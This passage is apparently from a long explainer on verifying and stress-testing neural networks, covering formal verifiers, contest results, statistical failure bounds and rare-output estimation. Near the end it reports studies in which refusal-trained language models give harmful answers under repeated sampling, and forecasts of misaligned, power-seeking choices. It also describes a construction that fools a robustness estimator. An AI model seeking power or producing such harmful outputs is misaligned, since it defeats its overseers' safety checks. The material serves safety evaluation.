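A verifier is sound if everything it claims to prove is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer.

### Passing ranges through the network

The simplest method replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. Take the hidden peak, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1 − 10|x₁ − 0.37| − 10|x₂ − 0.62|), which all 25 boundary tests missed. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, so the verifier can work through the network line by line:

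| Quantity | Range when both inputs run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A = max(0, x₁ − 0.37) | 0 to 0.63 |
| B = max(0, 0.37 − x₁) | 0 to 0.37 |
| C = max(0, x₂ − 0.62) | 0 to 0.38 |
| D = max(0, 0.62 − x₂) | 0 to 0.62 |
| S = 1 − 10(A + B + C + D) | −19 to 1 |
| f = max(0, S) | 0 to 1 |

S is highest when A, B, C and D are all 0, and lowest when all four are at the top of their ranges. Limits calculated this way are called interval bounds. A single pass of the calculation proves that f never exceeds 1, and the range it gives, 0 to 1, is exact. The ten-input version needs only the same calculation with 21 units, even though random tests would almost never hit its peak.

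The range for S is too wide. A reaches 0.63 only when x₁ is 1, and B reaches 0.37 only when x₁ is 0, so they cannot both be at their highest at the same time. The true minimum of S is −11.5. The error does not affect the result here because the last unit turns every negative number into 0.

### When the ranges are too wide

In most networks, the excess remains. Consider g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), where x runs from 0 to 1. It rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there, so its true range is 0 to 0.5. But max(0, x) ranges from 0 to 1 and max(0, x − 0.5) ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the interval bounds on g are 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

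The bounds are sound because they contain the true range, but they are loose. A tester who wanted to prove that g never exceeds 0.6 would get no answer. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds:

| Pieces | Proved range of g |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
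| 0 to 0.5, with the upper half in two pieces | 0 to 0.75 |
| 0 to 0.5, with the upper half in ten pieces | 0 to 0.55 |

Eleven pieces are enough to prove the property. Unlike a grid of tests, this method needs no Lipschitz constant, because each calculation covers every point in its piece. But as with a grid, the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of ten input ranges into ten pieces gives 10¹⁰ boxes.

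### Replacing ranges with lines

Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for both units of g depending on the same x. The verifier can instead record each unit's output as a formula in x. When x is above 0.5, both units are on, so g = x − (x − 0.5). The x cancels, which gives an exact bound of 0.5.

This works once the verifier has determined whether each unit is on or off. If a unit is on for part of the region and off for the rest, no single line describes it. Linear relaxation encloses the unit's graph between two lines, one above and one below.

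An example is h(x) = P − Q, where P = max(0, x − 0.25), Q = max(0, x − 0.75) and x again runs from 0 to 1. The graph of P never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so P is at most 0.75x. The graph of Q never falls below the line 0.75(x − 0.75). Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

h ≤ 0.75x − 0.75(x − 0.75) = 0.5625.

Interval bounds would give 0.75, and the true maximum is 0.5. The lower line for Q could have had any slope from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0.75 gives the tightest result. Modern verifiers adjust such slopes automatically.

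### Splitting on the units

The verifier can remove the remaining slack in h by splitting the inputs into those where P is off and those where it is on. If P is off, x is at most 0.25, so Q is off too and h is 0. If P is on, it equals x − 0.25 exactly, and Q is never less than x − 0.75, so h is at most 0.5. Together the two cases prove that the exact maximum of h is 0.5.

Branch-and-bound applies this idea repeatedly:

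1. Compute bounds for the region. If they prove the property there, the region needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, try some inputs in the region. If one breaks the condition, return it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the region, either by dividing an input's range or by fixing one unit as on or off, and treat each part in the same way.

For a ReLU network, splitting on units must eventually give an answer, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off. But N undecided units can produce up to 2ᴺ cases, so the method is practical only when bounds rule out large groups of cases at once, or when fixing one unit settles others, as fixing P as off settled Q.

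### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks much larger than earlier tools could handle. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The developers tried replacing the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

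Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network scores five options ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues note that this cannot prove that no faulty behaviour exists in encounters between the simulated ones.

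Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It treats the sum entering each ReLU unit and the unit's output as separate variables, and at first allows values that break the ReLU rule relating them. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve the rest. Reluplex solved eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three of them within a four-hour limit.

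The main experiment checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
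| 4. The same, if it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 6. If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

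Properties 5, 9 and 10 each concerned a single network, and Reluplex proved each in 5 to 28 hours. Proving property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units in just one network.

The two properties were false for different reasons. Property 2 was too strict, and the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may rate another turn higher even when the other aircraft is far away. For property 8, the counterexample showed a real disagreement between the network and the original lookup table, which served as the test oracle. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

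Larger regions were much harder to check. Reluplex settled property 3, which covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and angles within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, but not property 7, which covers every angle and the full range of distances and speeds. Katz and colleagues also tested how far all five inputs could move from a chosen point without changing the advice. For one point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

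### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, but anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network once.

The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The question is whether any assignment of values satisfies all the clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

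y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if none is. Where a clause requires a variable to be false, the network uses 1 − q. The results for n clauses add up to n only if the assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the puzzle does not allow. The paper's formula for excluding these values fails because it returns 0 at x = 0.5, and the paper's condition accepts 0. The theorem still holds, because the formula can be replaced with x − max(0, 2x − 1). This expression is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so the property can require it to be 0 for every input.

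NP-completeness makes it very unlikely that any verifier will be fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools in this annual contest solved, within the time limits, all 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

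### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The organisers of the 2026 contest ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems use the same ten properties as the 2017 Reluplex study, in which Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check property 1, counting only the networks where it succeeded. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

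| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which problems the contest includes. Nearly a third come from the small sentence classifiers, and the participants vote on which problem sets count. The number of parameters in a network is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. For example, some VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided.

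Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the results are still modest. One problem set used six image classifiers trained this way. The most accurate on CIFAR-10 labelled 85.37% of ordinary test images correctly. When every pixel value could change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved the answer correct for only 60.28% of those test images. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN reached no answer in 5% of 60,000 attempts. The contest used 60 problems from this set, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool settled 38.

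### Can the proofs be trusted?

A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one wrong answer on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so readers can't tell from the totals how many proofs were false. Agate has the largest total, 955, and its developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

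The contest can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, a tool called ACT reported that every property held, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. But the people who proposed the problems had already removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose tools that give false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest. Its result on these problems may be a real advance or a mistake.

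One contestant, SobolBox, searches for the highest and lowest outputs by spreading test inputs evenly over the region and then adjusting the best ones to push the output further up or down. If the extremes it finds satisfy the property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. It still answered 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems correctly. These problems have only five inputs, so a good search often finds the true extremes. The organisers penalised it for only two answers in the whole contest.

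Checking a counterexample takes one run, but a proof may rest on millions of splits. The organisers eventually want every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would also help with tools such as Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second with no penalties.

### Proving that a response only rises

Verification can prove that a response is monotone, and a tester then needs only two tests to find its extremes. On each piece of a ReLU network, the slope depends only on which units are on. In g, the unit max(0, x) is on for every x above 0 and contributes a slope of 1. The unit max(0, x − 0.5) subtracts a slope of 0 or 1. The slope of g is therefore never negative, so g never falls. Tests at x = 0 and x = 1 then give its exact range, 0 to 0.5, whereas interval bounds on g itself gave −0.5 to 1.

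A more general method is to give the verifier two copies of the network. Both copies get the same inputs, except that one input is higher in the second. The verifier then checks whether the second copy's output can ever be lower than the first's. This doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check a related property, that similar inputs anywhere in the input space always get similar scores, but succeeded only on small networks.

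The 2026 contest included several problems of this kind. One set contained networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. The estimate should never fall as the query becomes broader. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the wider set, which also covers limits on prediction errors. In another set, called "monotonic ACAS Xu", all 50 properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. The organisers had not yet published a description of these properties, but if the name is accurate, the result is a reason not to assume that a trained network is monotone.

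Some monotonicity properties apply only near a chosen input. For example, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, along with monotonicity properties for shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. Proving one of these properties allows the two-test shortcut only within the shift it covers.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without using the model's weights. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value usually follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This procedure is itself a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

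Moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies given each label changes only gradually. Suppose 84% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". The worst case for "cat" is a flat decision boundary at a distance of σ, the standard deviation of the noise, because 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. Even then, the image has to move by σ before the share falls to half. No change smaller than σ can therefore alter the smoothed classifier's label, however the original classifier works internally.

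Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for this kind of noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified that answers for 49% of the images would stay correct under any change shorter than 0.5. No other certification method had worked on ImageNet at the time. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

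This guarantee differs from a verifier's proof in two ways. First, there is a small chance that it is false, because the developer has to estimate the 84% from a sample of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes it as probabilistic for this reason. Second, it applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose a classifier labels an input "high" when the hidden peak f exceeds 0.5, and "low" otherwise. With σ = 0.1, only about 8% of noisy copies of the input at the top of the peak get the label "high", so the smoothed classifier labels even that input "low". The smoothed classifier is stable because averaging has removed the peak, but the original classifier still has it.

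The standard noise is equally strong in every direction, so it certifies only a ball around the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify other shapes and notes that several researchers have found negative results for smoothing.

### Small regions and missing properties

Most of the contest's image problems are about whether a small change to one chosen photograph can alter its label. One set of problems concerns a robot's camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one photograph does not cover the next one the camera takes, so even thousands of these proofs leave most of the input space unexamined.

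Verifiers can cover the whole input space when a model has few inputs. In another set of 12 problems, the task is to determine whether small control systems, with two to six inputs, meet safety conditions in every possible state. Three tools solved all 12, proving half of the properties and finding counterexamples to the rest.

For images, the property that matters is often impossible to write as a condition on pixel values. A car should detect every pedestrian, but nobody can define "pedestrian" that way. One set of contest problems avoids this by attaching an image generator to the network under test. The generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a car at that distance. The property to prove is that the network's distance estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The verifier needs to consider only five inputs, but the proof covers only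 pictures this generator can produce, and it depends on the generator drawing the car at the right distance.

The sentence classifiers use a similar workaround. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input. Each region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The property held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes. A counterexample in one of the other boxes may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model.

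### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the result of each operation. The order of additions, which varies between chips and software, can therefore change the output slightly. The organisers of the 2025 VNN-COMP contest found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another.

In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of violating the property by 0.0001 or less, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. These rules make the contest repeatable, though a network whose output is very close to a limit may still give a different result on another machine.

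Verifiers round their own calculations too. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

If the tester knows how large the rounding error can be, the usual remedy is to prove a slightly stricter property. For example, if errors can reach 0.01, the tester can guarantee that the computed score never exceeds 1,500 by proving that the exact score never exceeds 1,499.99.

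## What can statistics say about extremes that no test has shown?

If a tester cannot read a model's weights, or the model is too large for a verifier, the tester can still treat the tests as a random sample. The tester can then draw a conclusion about how often the system fails, with a known risk of error, whatever the shape of the response and however many inputs there are. To estimate how extreme the worst response is, the tester needs a further assumption about responses nobody has seen.

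### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws N inputs at random from the same source. The chance that all N tests pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1%, a run of 300 tests will all pass about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore reject any failure rate of 1% or more, at a 5% risk of error.

In general, solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives

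p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. It means that a system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such test campaigns.

The formula does not contain the number of input variables or the steepness of the response. But if a million random tests of the hidden peak with ten input variables all return 0, the tester can conclude only that at most three in a million possible inputs give any other response. That conclusion is correct even though the response reaches 1 at the peak.

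### Three billion hours

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one per 10⁹ hours, so demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. A single failure in N hours raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/N to 4.7/N. If the developer then corrects the fault, the earlier hours strictly no longer count, because they were run on a different program.

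*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether redundancy could make very low failure rates practical to demonstrate. Suppose two separately written programs each fail about once in 32,000 hours. Showing this for each program takes about 95,000 hours of testing, which a hundred copies could complete in 40 days. If the two programs' failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10⁹ hours. But separate programmers can make the same mistakes, and showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the pair as one system. There is little reason to expect trained models to fail independently either. When two very different digit classifiers in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments both misclassified an altered digit, they usually gave it the same wrong label.

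Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. If the tester starts with practically no knowledge, the chance that a system will run for another s hours after t hours without a failure is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another year. After testing, a tester can be confident of a failure rate as low as one in 10⁹ hours only if they had strong grounds for believing it before the tests began.

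*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the calculation for driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, road accidents killed 1.09 people per 100 million vehicle miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires counting nearly a hundred deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) mentions demands that such cars be up to 100 times safer than human drivers, which would lower the target to below one death per 10¹⁰ miles.

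Software that runs on its own is quicker to test than a car. At a million tests a second, three billion tests of a fast classifier take 50 minutes. The hard part is finding three billion realistic inputs and judging the outputs.

### When does the limit hold?

A statistical limit on the failure rate applies only if the tester samples inputs from the same distribution that the system will meet in use. Suppose a car always fails in light haze, and haze occurs on one drive in 2,000. A tester who tries 3,000 random drives has a 22% chance of seeing no failure, and would then report an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. That limit is correct, since the true rate is 0.05%. But if the owner moves to a valley with haze on one drive in ten, the car fails on 10% of drives, a hundred times the limit. An attacker who can choose the input can make the car fail every time.

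The tests must also be independent. A thousand consecutive frames from a car's camera show nearly the same scene, so they may provide little more evidence than one test. The system must also stay the same, so a developer who retrains the model every month must restart the count each time. Finally, the test oracle must detect failures. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N.

Even when all these conditions hold, the limit does not show where the failures lie or how serious they are. A scratched bumper and a death each count as one failure unless the tester counts them separately, in which case each kind of failure needs its own 3/N limit.

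### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling lets a tester make dangerous conditions more common in simulation than they are in reality and correct for this afterwards. The tester weights each simulated drive by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose haze occurs on one drive in 10,000 and the car fails on a fifth of hazy drives, so the true failure rate is 2 in 100,000. The tester simulates 1,000 drives and puts haze in half of them. About 100 drives fail. Each hazy drive has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. The typical error is about 10%. Ordinary random sampling would need about five million drives to be as accurate.

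This works because the tester knew that haze mattered. If the car fails in another condition that occurs on one drive in 10,000, the 1,000 simulated drives will probably not include it, and the estimate will be too low. The estimates would average out to the correct value over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the method only once.

The problem also gets worse as the number of inputs grows, because the weight of a test is the product of one factor for each input the tester has shifted. If each factor has an average square of 1.1, which is a small distortion, the product over 100 independent inputs has an average square of about 14,000. A few tests then carry almost all the weight. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods for driverless cars handle only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

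The "curse of rarity" affects training as well as testing. If only one in a million recorded moments of driving matters for safety, the rest mostly add noise when a developer calculates how to improve the system. Under a simplifying assumption, discarding the uninformative data would provably cut the variance of that calculation by a factor of a million. But someone first has to identify the informative moments, which include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show what the car did right.

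Testers can also learn from near misses. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, instead of judging whether the car drove correctly. The tester then estimates how likely this measure is to fall below a threshold in ordinary traffic.

A continuous measure also makes multilevel splitting possible. The tester runs many random drives, keeps the most dangerous tenth, makes altered but still realistic copies of them, keeps the most dangerous tenth of those, and so on. If it takes nine rounds to reach a collision, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁹, or 10⁻⁹, and the estimate takes thousands of runs instead of billions. With the hidden peak, the method fails at the first round, because every test returns 0 and there is no top tenth to keep. A tester who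 can read the sum entering the network's last unit can rank the tests by that sum instead, since it rises towards the peak from every direction.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail instead of estimating the probability of failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres. It is rewarded for causing a near-collision and penalised for each improbable event. The search produces a plausible accident that engineers can study.

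### Extrapolating from the largest values

Engineers who build flood defences have perhaps a century of river levels but need to know how high the water will rise once in a thousand years. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, deals with this problem. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest values from many batches of random measurements approaches one of three shapes as the batches grow. The Fréchet shape has a long tail with no upper limit, the Gumbel shape has a tail that thins out much faster, and the reverse Weibull shape stops at a definite highest value. Engineers fit one of these shapes to the observed maxima and use it to estimate the level for rarer events.

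A fitted reverse Weibull curve is attractive to testers because its end-point estimates the model's maximum. Fitting the curve means assuming that the largest values in the sample follow the same pattern as the even larger values outside it.

A narrow peak breaks that assumption. If 0.3 times the first input is added to the response with the ten-input peak, a million random tests will almost certainly all miss the peak, and their results will be spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. The fit will be excellent and will put the maximum at 0.3 with a tiny margin of error, but the true maximum is above 1. No check on the data could reveal the mistake, because a model without the peak would have produced the same results. Extrapolation works when the extreme values have the same causes as the merely large ones. There are physical reasons to expect this of river levels, unless a dam bursts, but a trained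 network's extreme values can come from a separate linear piece anywhere in its input space.

### CLEVER and the staircase

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses extreme value theory to estimate how far an image is from a classifier's decision boundary. Suppose the correct label scores 2 points more than another label. If this lead never shrinks by more than 4 points per unit of change near the image, no change shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 can make the other label win. The lead's local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the lead can change near the image, therefore gives a safe distance.

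To compute their score, CLEVER, a program estimates this constant from random points near the image. It calculates the slope of the lead at each point and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these values. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* identifies the end-point of this distribution as the estimate of the steepest slope. Dividing the lead by that slope gives the distance, and the score is the smallest such distance over all other labels, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

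This improves on taking the steepest slope sampled, which is usually too low. CLEVER also estimates a distance within which there is no boundary, whereas an adversarial example shows only that the boundary is at most a certain distance away. Weng and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with the sizes of the changes that strong attacks needed, including on large ImageNet classifiers.

Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and built a network on which the estimate fails. He took a network that is easy to fool and added a first step that rounds every input value to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, 255 steps from lowest to highest. The graph of this step is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so the slope at a random point is 0, and CLEVER rates the network as constant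 and therefore impossible to fool. Ordinary digital images already use these levels, so the rounding doesn't change them and the network is as easy to fool as before.

CLEVER is meant only for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase with vertical jumps has none, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. Narrower ramps reduce the chance that any sampled point lies on one. He also pointed out that rounding in computer arithmetic can flatten slopes in a similar way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

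A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), calculated slopes with a smooth approximation in place of the rounding step. This repairs the estimate if the tester knows the step is there, as Goodfellow had already granted, but his objection stands if the tester does not know. CLEVER is reasonable for comparing ordinary networks, but a high score does not guarantee robustness.

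### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether it is possible to estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in a sample. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranks as most likely on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates using about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

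Two of their methods use importance sampling and look for inputs that make the model produce the token. One scores each position in the input separately, so it captures only linear effects. The other changes one token at a time but scores the input as a whole, so it can also use interactions between tokens. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions.

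A third method does not require finding such an input. It splits the model's internal activity on each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than fitting a bell curve to the token's score. Fitting a bell curve was hardly better than guessing the same constant for every token.

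Despite this result, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not depend on search. They give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that searching for an input that produces a given output is hopeless. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate, by treating the function's output as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found a weakness in how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were 0 and their error measure could not handle zeros. In practice, a tester does not have the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave 0 for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The recombination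 method overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. It scores each state by the target token's lead over its strongest rival, which gives the search a direction even when the lead is far below 0. Its estimates were less biased than recombination's but more scattered. Which method was better depended on the penalty for guessing too low, since recombination tends to guess too high. Their method also relies on an assumed distribution for the internal activity, and they attributed some of its worst underestimates to errors in that distribution's tails. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

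In these experiments the input is random and the model always gives its top-ranked token. In ordinary use a model chooses at random among likely tokens, so the same request can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its top-ranked token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4 the figures were 1% and 27.1%.

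To avoid 10,000 runs per request, researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. The copy often gave harmful answers, and the researchers weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Brute-force sampling cannot confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 runs would usually contain no harmful answer. Another program judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes also affect the estimates. Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

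### Forecasting the worst request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict, from a small sample, how likely the worst of many requests is to produce a harmful output. For each request in the sample, they measured p, the probability of a particular harmful output. They assumed that the highest values of −log(−log p) have a Gumbel tail, so −log p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

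Suppose the worst of 100 requests has −log p = 12, a probability of 6 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has −log p = 9, about 1 in 8,000. The tenfold increase in requests has multiplied −log p by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for 10,000 requests is 9 × 0.75 = 6.75, a probability of about 0.1%, and for 100,000 it is about 0.6%. The actual forecasts used a straight line fitted to the ten highest values in the sample.

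The misuse tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both). Samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. Other forecasts extrapolated further, but none by more than about three orders of magnitude. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the values of −log(−log p) in the sample. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

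| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, from 1,000 requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last row comes from a separate test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which misaligned choices included those that gave the model more power. A system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model.

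An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so most errors were overestimates, which are safer.

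These results are evidence that the extremes of a language model's behaviour often follow a pattern as the number of requests grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold. But the sampled and forecast requests came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt. Real services also receive billions of requests, far beyond the range they checked. The method would miss a single phrase that triggers a harmful answer but resembles nothing in the sample.

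### A proposed safety certificate

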